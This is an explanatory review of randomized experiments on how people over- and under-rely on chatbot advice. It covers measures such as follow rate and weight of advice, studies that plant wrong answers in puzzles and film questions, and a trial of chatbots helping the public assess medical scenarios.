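# Large randomized experiments on overreliance on conversational AI advice

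## What overreliance means and how an experiment measures it

Overreliance on AI advice means following advice from an AI system when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right. Researchers studied both in cockpit automation and forecasting formulas long before chatbots existed. The subject matters more now because people ask chatbots about their health, work and relationships. These chatbots are built on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and reply in ordinary language. According to a 2025 analysis cited in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users, and most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance. Some of the answers are wrong, but logs of ordinary conversations seldom show which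 ones, or what the user did next. Researchers therefore run experiments with questions whose answers they already know.

Both terms describe what people do, which is separate from whether they trust the system. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer because checking takes too long. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and they also count it as overreliance when someone gives a system a task it should not have. Experiments mostly use the narrower sense of accepting a wrong answer, because researchers can count how often that happens.

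### Follow rate and discrimination

Any single piece of advice is right or wrong, and the user follows it or doesn't, which gives four cells.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Justified reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Justified rejection |

The follow rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's advice. Experiments need to report it separately for right and wrong advice. A person's discrimination is their follow rate for right advice minus their follow rate for wrong advice.

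Take a set of questions with two options each, on which the AI is right 80% of the time. With two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice lands on the right answer. A user who follows 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all questions right by following, and another 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% by rejecting, 78% in total. The same sum for some other users:

| Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Discrimination (percentage points) | Overall follow rate | Accuracy |
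| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 70% | 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 80% | 30% | 50 | 70% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 40 | 82% | 82% |

The first two users are equally accurate, but one follows wrong advice more than twice as often as the other, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone. The user who always follows the advice has the highest possible overreliance and is still more accurate than both.

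Following all the advice can therefore be sensible. In this example, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so choosing which advice to follow works better only if the user rejects wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice. The first user rejects wrong advice at three times the rate (30% against 10%) and the second at three and a half times (70% against 20%). Only the last user, at five times, does better than someone who follows all the advice. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If one wrong answer about a drug dose outweighs many right ones, accuracy is the wrong measure, and how often users follow wrong advice matters more.

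The overall follow rate has the same weakness. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) gave participants 12 loan applications with AI recommendations, 8 of which were right. A participant who followed two thirds of the recommendations could score 100% by rejecting the four wrong ones, or 33.3% (4 out of 12) by rejecting four right ones.

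Which of the two is at fault, the amount of following or the choice of what to follow, makes a practical difference. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, worked out a way to split the loss. They compare real participants with an ideal decision-maker who picks between the person's own answer and the AI's, then with a second ideal who must accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the participants did but chooses the best occasions. The gap between the two ideals is the loss from relying too much or too little. Whatever gap remains down to the real participants comes from poor discrimination. (Guo and colleagues say that a person "over-relies" when they side with the AI more often than the first ideal would, which is a different use of the word from the one above.)

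Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants sided with the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of their lost score came from siding with it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the AI less would have gained them almost nothing. The ideal in the main analysis is harsh because it in effect assumes knowledge of who was right on each question, but Guo and colleagues report that an ideal based on less information led to the same conclusions.

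Signal detection theory is another way to make the same split. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell two things apart, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person demands before saying yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement can both miss a shift in the criterion. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to ten datasets from tasks such as skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, where the AI gave a verdict or a probability and no conversation took place. When people's own judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. People therefore ended up wrong by rejecting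 right advice in about 14% of all cases, and by switching to wrong advice in under 3%. At least in those tasks, underreliance was by far the larger problem once people had formed a view.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Berger and colleagues could calculate those figures only because they knew what people thought before getting the advice. The usual way to find out is the judge-advisor design, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* traces to the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley. A participant (the judge) answers a question alone, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. The advisor was originally another person. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 collected a first answer.

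Recording a participant's first answer allows a more precise measure than the follow rate. Suppose a participant answers 100 questions and initially agrees with the AI on 70 of them, then switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the other 30. The final answers match the AI's on 82% of the questions, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. The switch fraction counts only the 30 questions where the two first disagreed, so it is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The agreement fraction is high mainly because the participant already agreed with the AI on most questions, and it doesn't show that they kept their own answer in most of the disagreements.

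*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the two standard measures for cases in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switches to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who started out right keeps their answer despite wrong advice. Berger and colleagues' figures of 34% and 80% are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, respectively.

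Researchers disagree about whether it is overreliance when someone answers wrongly, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. Raees and Papangelis note that it is under the older definition, since the person accepted wrong advice. The newer pair of measures excludes this case because the advice changed nothing. Both choices are reasonable, since the AI didn't cause the error but failed to correct it and may well have made the person more confident in it. However, two studies that classify this case differently can report different amounts of overreliance from the same behaviour.

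Some experiments don't ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes one that showed the AI's recommendation at the outset because many real decision-makers see it that way. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also displayed the chatbot's answer on the question page from the start. This design can't show whether the advice changed any one person's answer. If 70% of participants choose the wrong option that the AI recommended, some of them would have chosen it anyway. Adding a separate group that answers without AI lets researchers measure only the average effect. If 45% of that group choose the same wrong option, the advice raised the share by 25 percentage points.

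Asking for a first answer also has a drawback. It makes people think about the question before they see the AI's advice, and it may give them a position to defend. Neither need happen when someone types a question into a chatbot. There is little evidence on how much this matters. Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some committed to a prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation, while others saw it straight away, and the study found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, think this conclusion should be re-examined because the best attainable scores differed between the two conditions.

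For numerical answers the design has its own measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Say a participant guesses that a river is 400 km long, is advised that it is 600 km, and gives a final answer of 460 km. The weight of advice is (460 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 60 / 200 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so it can't measure reliance in that case.

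*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving halfway is a reasonable policy when two estimates are independent and honest, so people on average give advice too little weight, a tendency usually called egocentric discounting. However, the description affects people whether or not the advice is good, and a wrong number from an impressive source will move them further than it should.

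An average weight can also conceal a mixture of strategies, a warning that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats from Soll and Larrick. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopt it fully and seven who ignore it. If the advice is badly wrong, the first group makes ten modest errors and the second makes three large ones.

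### Why chance has to decide who gets the advice

Suppose a survey finds more mistaken beliefs about medicines among people who ask chatbots than among people who don't. The chatbots may have misled them, but it is just as possible that people who know little about medicines, or who can't easily see a doctor, are more likely to ask. Comparing users who check a chatbot's answers with users who don't raises a similar problem, because Yazan and colleagues found that the decision to check depended mainly on the person. Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, describes a study in which doctors' unaided detection of growths in the bowel fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. He treats the drop as no more than a signal, since other things may have changed between the two periods.

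Random assignment removes the difficulty by letting chance decide who gets which treatment. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in knowledge, caution and all other traits, including unmeasured ones, so a difference in their answers comes from the treatment. The treatment can be access to the AI or a feature of the AI, such as its tone. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave each of their 199 participants either a warm or a neutral chatbot, and also randomized which three of six questions it answered wrongly. Otherwise, the chatbot's errors would tend to fall on the hard questions, where people do badly with or without help.

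A control group does the same task without the thing being tested, to show what would have happened without it. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before analysing the data. This makes it hard for researchers to wait for the results and then pick whichever of the many reliance measures looks most striking.

### From cockpits to conversations

The oldest of these ideas comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with colleagues, gave people simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that was usually right. Participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed wrong instructions from it even though other instruments showed that it was mistaken. The researchers named this tendency automation bias. The second kind of error is overreliance as defined above. Around the same time, Parasuraman and Riley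 (1997) described misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures, which correspond to overreliance and underreliance.

In later work on forecasting, by contrast, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They named this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) then reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Yet *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites an experiment in which people adjusted less towards a piece of advice when it was labelled as statistical.

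The findings may conflict partly because of what participants had seen, since those in the 2015 experiments became averse to the algorithm after watching it err. Either way, a preference for one source over another doesn't measure overreliance. Someone can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still give it less weight than it deserves, or prefer the human and still follow the algorithm's wrong answers.

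In nearly all of this older work, the advice was a number, a label or an alarm, identical for everyone in the same condition. A conversation differs for each participant, because the user chooses what to ask, can object or demand reasons, and gets replies that depend on what they said. Jones and colleagues note that this could raise or lower reliance, because the user has more information for judging whether the adviser is competent, and the adviser can use rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority.

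Conversation also makes it harder to define what counts as following the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user choosing between options A and B. The chatbot may argue for both, decline to recommend either, or recommend one for reasons the user accepts, even though the user then chooses the other. An early reply can also change how the user frames the question, well before the user makes anything like a decision.

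Jones and colleagues leave the conversation unscripted but standardize what comes before and after it. Their participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In one of the experiments, some participants received only a one-line statement of the supposedly correct answer. Comparing them with the participants who had a conversation separates the effect of the conversation from the effect of being given an answer.

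The method only works for questions with a correct answer, and much of what people ask chatbots has none. For career or relationship advice, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring whether the person reached their goal, perhaps days or weeks later. Many things besides the chatbot affect that outcome, so random assignment and a control group matter even more in such a study.

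## Experiments that give people wrong answers on purpose

An ordinary chatbot's mistakes are unpredictable, so researchers who wait for them may collect few. Some researchers therefore make the chatbot give wrong answers, called planted errors, so that they know when its advice is wrong.

### How researchers plant an error

These experiments use questions with known correct answers and arrange for the AI to get some of them wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave a live chatbot hidden instructions about what to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) looked for questions that their model got wrong without being told to, and later replayed its recorded answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a method called a Wizard of Oz study, in which they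 wrote the suggestions themselves and told participants that they came from an AI.

Some experiments randomly assign people to get right advice on a puzzle, wrong advice on the same puzzle, or no AI help. Comparing the last two groups shows how much harm the wrong advice does.

Many of these experiments let participants decide whether to consult the AI, which is closer to real use. Comparing everyone who had access to the AI with everyone who didn't is still fair, because participants were randomly assigned to the two groups. But how often people who consulted the AI followed its advice is harder to interpret, because they chose to consult it and may have done so because they were stuck.

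### What wrong advice does to accuracy

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, including those in a small online replication of the first. They based their questions on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Many people have seen that puzzle before, so Shaw and Nave took their seven items from a reworded version of the test.

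In Study 1, 359 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory. A control group of 121 worked alone, and the other 238 had ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) next to each puzzle. They could ignore it or ask it anything. If they asked about the current puzzle, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

| | Puzzles answered correctly | Difference from no AI (percentage points) |
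| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 45.8% | |
| AI available, set to give right advice | 71.0% | +25.2 |
| AI available, set to give wrong advice | 31.5% | −14.3 |

These averages cover every puzzle on which the chatbot was available, but participants opened it on only 54.4% of the puzzles with right advice and 52.8% of those with wrong advice. Participants saw the wrong answer only if they opened the chat, so the whole loss should come from the puzzles on which they did. Dividing the 14.3-point loss (given as 15 in the paper's abstract) by 0.528 gives a loss of about 27 points on those puzzles. The same calculation for right advice gives a gain of about 46 points.

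In Study 1, once participants had opened the chat, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, a difference of only 13 points. The paper also gives a figure of 73.2% for following wrong advice, which pools all the experiments and so includes people who had a time limit and people who were paid for right answers and got feedback. Both wrong-advice figures are percentages of the cases in which a participant opened the chat and the advice was wrong, not percentages of participants. Participants followed wrong advice on about 42% (0.528 × 0.798) of all the Study 1 puzzles set to give it, including those where they never opened the chat.

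The 79.8% figure also overstates how often the chatbot misled people in those cases, because the planted answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves. Without AI, 54.2% of the answers were wrong, and Shaw explains in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that people who miss these puzzles generally give the intuitive answer. So perhaps half of those who asked would have given the same answer anyway. Subtracting 54.2 from 79.8 suggests that the advice added about 26 points, close to the 27 points from the other calculation. Both estimates are rough, since Shaw and Nave didn't record a first answer and the people who opened the chat may have been better or worse at the puzzles than average.

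Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and "cognitive offloading" for handing over part of a task while continuing to think about it. In the pooled data, they count 73.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers as surrender because participants followed them, and 19.7% as offloading because participants rejected them and got the puzzle right. In the other 7.1%, participants rejected the advice and still got the puzzle wrong. But someone who had already reached the same wrong answer alone, then asked the chatbot and saw it agree, would also count as having surrendered. The behaviour is consistent with people switching off their judgment, but the experiments don't show how much thinking anyone did.

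Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, participants with access rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 in the control group, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get wrong advice more often weren't reliably less confident. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and their ratings didn't clearly differ between puzzles with right and wrong advice.

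### When people can say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored each response as right or wrong. Outside a test, a person who doesn't know something can leave the question open, which is often better than acting on a guess. Marcoccia and colleagues' main outcome was judgment suspension, which means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", when that option is available. They also counted blank responses and random typing as suspension, but they counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

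The five experiments had 3,132 participants and used the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People seldom write about such details online, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. The experiments used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

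In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions, and some of them could send each question to the live model. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those with AI. The tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment on 310 new people using recorded answers. Participants who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers, chosen at random. People without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those with AI.

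Studies 2 to 4 added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know". Participants in Study 2 (812 people) also gave confidence ratings. Study 3 (843 people) dropped the ratings and repeated the payment rule beside every question. In Study 4 (853 people), the advice appeared on the page automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

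| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice shown unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice shown unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

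Judgment suspension falls in every row. The fall is about as large in Study 4 as in Study 3, so it doesn't depend on people choosing to ask. Its size depends on how willing people were to decline in the first place, which varied a lot. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence ratings in Study 2 encouraged guessing, which would explain why only 17% of the answers in that study's control group were refusals.

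The drop in correct answers is the more worrying result. Across the conditions without money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must have given up an answer that they knew, or would have guessed correctly, for the AI's wrong one. If the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, the number of wrong answers would have risen while the number of correct ones stayed the same. People with AI were also much more confident in their answers. In Study 2, their average confidence without money at stake was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. With money at stake, the averages were 73.5 and 37.7.

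The wrong answers may have lowered accuracy slightly more than the table suggests. One of the three recorded answers about the turtle in the film *Momo* was that it is green, and the paper's list of acceptable answers includes green. A third of the people who asked about the turtle saw that answer, and anyone who copied it presumably scored a point. If everyone who saw it in Study 4 copied it, those copies would make up 5.6% of all answers (1 in 18), which is most of the 7% that were correct when no money was at stake.

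Another limitation is that nobody in these experiments got reliably good advice. The results therefore can't show whether participants followed right advice more often than wrong advice, or whether they could tell the two apart at all. They also don't show whether it is generally harmful for people to stop answering "I don't know". With a chatbot that is usually right, answering more questions would mostly be an improvement. All five experiments also used the same six questions, so the effect may differ in size on other material.

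### Time pressure, money and effort

If people follow wrong advice because they aren't thinking hard, they should follow it more often when they have less time and less often when they have a reason to care. Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure in their Study 2. All 485 participants could use the chatbot on six puzzles and worked on one without it, which came at a random point and served as the baseline. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

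Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles. On the puzzle without AI, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people didn't open the chatbot more often under time pressure (49.9% of puzzles, versus 53.9% without time pressure), and they followed wrong advice at about the same rate (72.3% versus 74.6%). Time pressure more clearly changed what happened when people rejected wrong advice. In the pooled data, people who opened the chat and got wrong advice reached the right answer in 6.2% of cases under time pressure, about 12 percentage points less than without it.

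The time limit's effect on accuracy depended on how often participants used the chatbot and whether its advice was correct. Participants who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the timed puzzles when the advice was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. Those who used it once or never solved 34.0%. Correct advice more than made up for the lost time, but participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so part of the gap could reflect what kind of person uses one often.

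Study 3 tried to make people more careful. Half of its 450 participants earned $0.20 for each right answer plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and also got feedback, meaning that they learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The follow rates among those who opened the chat were:

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Discrimination (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
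| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

This is a large improvement. People also followed correct advice slightly more than before, so general suspicion of the AI doesn't explain it. The design can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback.

The accuracy figures are less encouraging. Payment and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the puzzle without AI, and from 30.7% to 45.5% on puzzles with wrong advice. Accuracy with wrong advice was therefore 11.7 points lower than accuracy without AI when people had no payment or feedback, and 18.7 points lower when they had both. Each baseline comes from a single puzzle per person, so this doesn't establish that the gap grew, but there's no sign that it shrank. With payment and feedback, people were better at rejecting wrong advice at least partly because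 they were better at the puzzles.

Marcoccia and colleagues tested money on its own, and the effect was smaller. With 10 cents at stake, participants asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.44 without money at stake, and on 4.53 in Study 3, compared with 5.27. Participants with AI also got more answers right when money was at stake. In Study 3, though, they still got 76% of the questions wrong, with 16% right and 8% declined, and lost about 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

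The main preregistered prediction about stakes failed. Marcoccia and colleagues expected money to make people say "I don't know" more often, and expected this effect to be weaker when AI was available. But across the three experiments, the effect of money differed by only −3.4, −2.8 and +1.2 percentage points between people with AI and people without, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. The paper concludes that AI and money acted largely independently.

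That conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. In Study 3, money raised judgment suspension from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The rises are similar in points (9 and 6), but proportionally money had a greater effect on people with AI, the opposite of the prediction. Their rate rose more than fourfold, while the rate without AI rose by less than a third. Either way, money did little to close the gap, since 8% is still far below the 32% among people with neither AI nor money at stake.

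A bonus for accuracy had no clear effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Half of the participants knew that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75. A bonus can motivate people to recheck a table, but it can't teach them emissions accounting. This one may have been too small or seemed out of reach, and Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already doing their best at a hard task.

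The same experiment also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Everyone could accept a suggestion by marking it correct. To reject one, half of the participants had to mark it incorrect and also find and type the correct figure, while the others only had to mark it incorrect. The extra work made people reject fewer suggestions, both wrong ones (more overreliance) and right ones (less underreliance). These effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

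The effort of correcting a suggestion changed how often people caught errors, though Beck and colleagues describe the tendency as weak. In signal-detection terms, the extra work shifted people's criterion for objecting but did little for their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Participants reviewed displayed figures and had no conversation, but chatbot users face a similar imbalance because accepting an answer takes no work and rejecting it means finding another one.

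### Was it a mistake to follow the advice?

Someone who believes a chatbot is usually right, and is less sure of their own answer, has good reason to follow its advice, even when it turns out to be wrong. On this view, people who accept planted errors are using a sensible policy in a situation designed to make it fail, and it's misleading to call the result a failure of judgment.

Shaw and Nave accept much of this and write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Nave told The Capitol Forum that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". He emphasized the findings that people given wrong advice did worse than they would have with no AI and were also more confident.

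The first of these doesn't answer the objection, because anyone who follows advice will do worse when it is wrong. The relevant measure is how they do overall. In Study 1 the chatbot was right only about half the time, which is very poor for a chatbot, and access to it still helped on average. With right and wrong advice weighted equally, participants with AI got about 51% of the puzzles right, against 45.8% for those without. Right advice raised scores by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered them by 14.3, so the chatbot only had to be right 36% of the time for access to help on average. Participants in Study 3 who received payment and feedback had less to gain, because they were better at the puzzles. They got 63.3% right with the chatbot and 64.2% without it.

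A better reply is that these puzzles are easy to check. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that participants needed only a little verification to find out whether the AI was wrong. Adding up the prices of the bat and the ball takes a few seconds, and even someone with good reason to trust a chatbot should be willing to do that if the answer matters. In Study 1 it arguably didn't matter much, since a wrong answer had no real consequence. When right answers earned money and feedback exposed the mistakes, the rate of rejecting wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, which suggests that many participants could catch the error but hadn't tried to.

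Shaw and Nave also argue that if people deferred to the AI because they believed it was accurate, feedback should have weakened their deference. It did, but participants still followed wrong advice 57.7% of the time. This result is hard to interpret because someone who can't solve a puzzle, and has learned that the chatbot is right about half the time, may still do best by copying its answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design removes the objection altogether. The advice was usually wrong, so in their view the drop in judgment suspension can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know that the advice was usually wrong, and whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person has reason to believe at the time. Nobody can work out the colour of a football shirt by thinking harder, so participants could still have had reason to defer to the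 AI, even though its advice rarely helped.

These people probably misjudged when a chatbot can be trusted. Their confidence averaged about 76 out of 100 in answers that were right 10% of the time, which is a serious error whether or not each choice made sense given that confidence. A direct test would vary how often the AI is right, tell some participants the true rate, and see whether they follow its advice less and say "I don't know" more as the rate falls. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces judgment suspension to the same degree.

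### Why these are not rates for daily life

The researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong, which was on about half of the puzzles for Shaw and Nave and on nearly every film question for Marcoccia and colleagues. They also chose questions that could produce errors. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the six film questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but answered most of the others correctly, including those about the hairstyle, the football uniform and the pet cat. Someone who asked one of those models instead of Step 3.5 Flash would have been right to follow most of its answers.

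The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Beck and colleagues planted several kinds in the same task. Participants caught 82% of the suggestions with a misspelt or invented number and about 77% of those that took a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the conceptual errors, which they could not recognize without understanding the accounting rules. A researcher who planted only misspelt numbers would conclude that people are fairly vigilant, even though these participants accepted most of the conceptual errors.

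To estimate the harm in ordinary use, researchers would have to multiply the share of answers that are wrong by the share of wrong answers that people follow. If people followed 80% of wrong answers, a chatbot that was wrong half the time would mislead them on up to 40% of their questions, and one that was wrong 5% of the time on up to 4%. But the 80% might not stay fixed. It could be higher for a more accurate chatbot, because people might check less if they rarely found mistakes, and the mistakes might be harder to spot. It could be lower in ordinary use, because people may be more careful about their own health or money than about a puzzle in a paid online study.

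## Trials of ordinary chatbots on health, politics and personal problems

Some researchers let the chatbot answer as it normally would, without planting errors. It then makes the same kinds of mistakes, and as often, as it would for someone using it at home. Users also contribute to these mistakes, because vague or misleading questions tend to get worse replies.

The drawback is that researchers can't assign the errors at random, because nobody knows beforehand when the advice will be wrong. They have to judge the replies afterwards. If people who got wrong advice do badly, the advice may have misled them, but they may also have got it because they misunderstood their problem and described it badly. A comparison with a control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of having the chatbot, right and wrong answers together.

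### Medical scenarios

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024, and reported it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Participants read short medical scenarios written as if they had the symptoms. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). For each one, participants chose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others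 had listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers.

The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. People in three of the groups had to consult a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before it replies. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses, at most two per person.

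Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no participant involved. The table compares those results with what the models suggested in conversations with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Names a relevant condition, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
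| Chooses the right level of care, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | 56.3% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, much worse than the models did alone.

They were also worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. This means the control group named a relevant condition in at most about 48% of responses. The groups didn't clearly differ in how well they chose the level of care. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, with or without a chatbot.

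The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may be somewhat inflated. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was a match, so a model that lists many possible conditions has more chances than the participants, who listed 1.33 on average.

### Where the right answers went missing

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 68.6% of conversations with people. Much of this gap of about 26 percentage points probably came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person added more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which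 narrowed what the model was likely to discuss.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer first and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, a model wrote about one unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model advised someone playing a patient in Britain to call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

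Even so, more of the failures came after the model had named a relevant condition. If the model named one in 68.6% of conversations and people gave one in at most 34.5% of their answers, then in at least 34% of all cases the person had a right answer on the screen and left it out. At best, people used a relevant suggestion about half the time. Shaw and Nave's participants followed correct advice far more often, probably in part because their chatbot gave a single definite answer, while these models gave users several possibilities to choose from.

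People weren't good at choosing the relevant conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than the 34% or so expected from picking suggestions at random.

### How much of this was overreliance?

Bean and colleagues don't divide the failures into overreliance and underreliance, but their figures put limits on both. People failed to name a relevant condition in at least 65.5% of cases. In at least 34% of all cases, they failed even though the model had named one, which is underreliance by the usual definition. In at most 31%, they failed and the model hadn't named one either. Even if people copied the model's wrong suggestions in all of these cases, following advice that named no relevant condition would explain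 fewer than half of the failures.

The true share is probably lower, because some people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Bean and colleagues didn't collect people's initial answers, so we can't tell how many.

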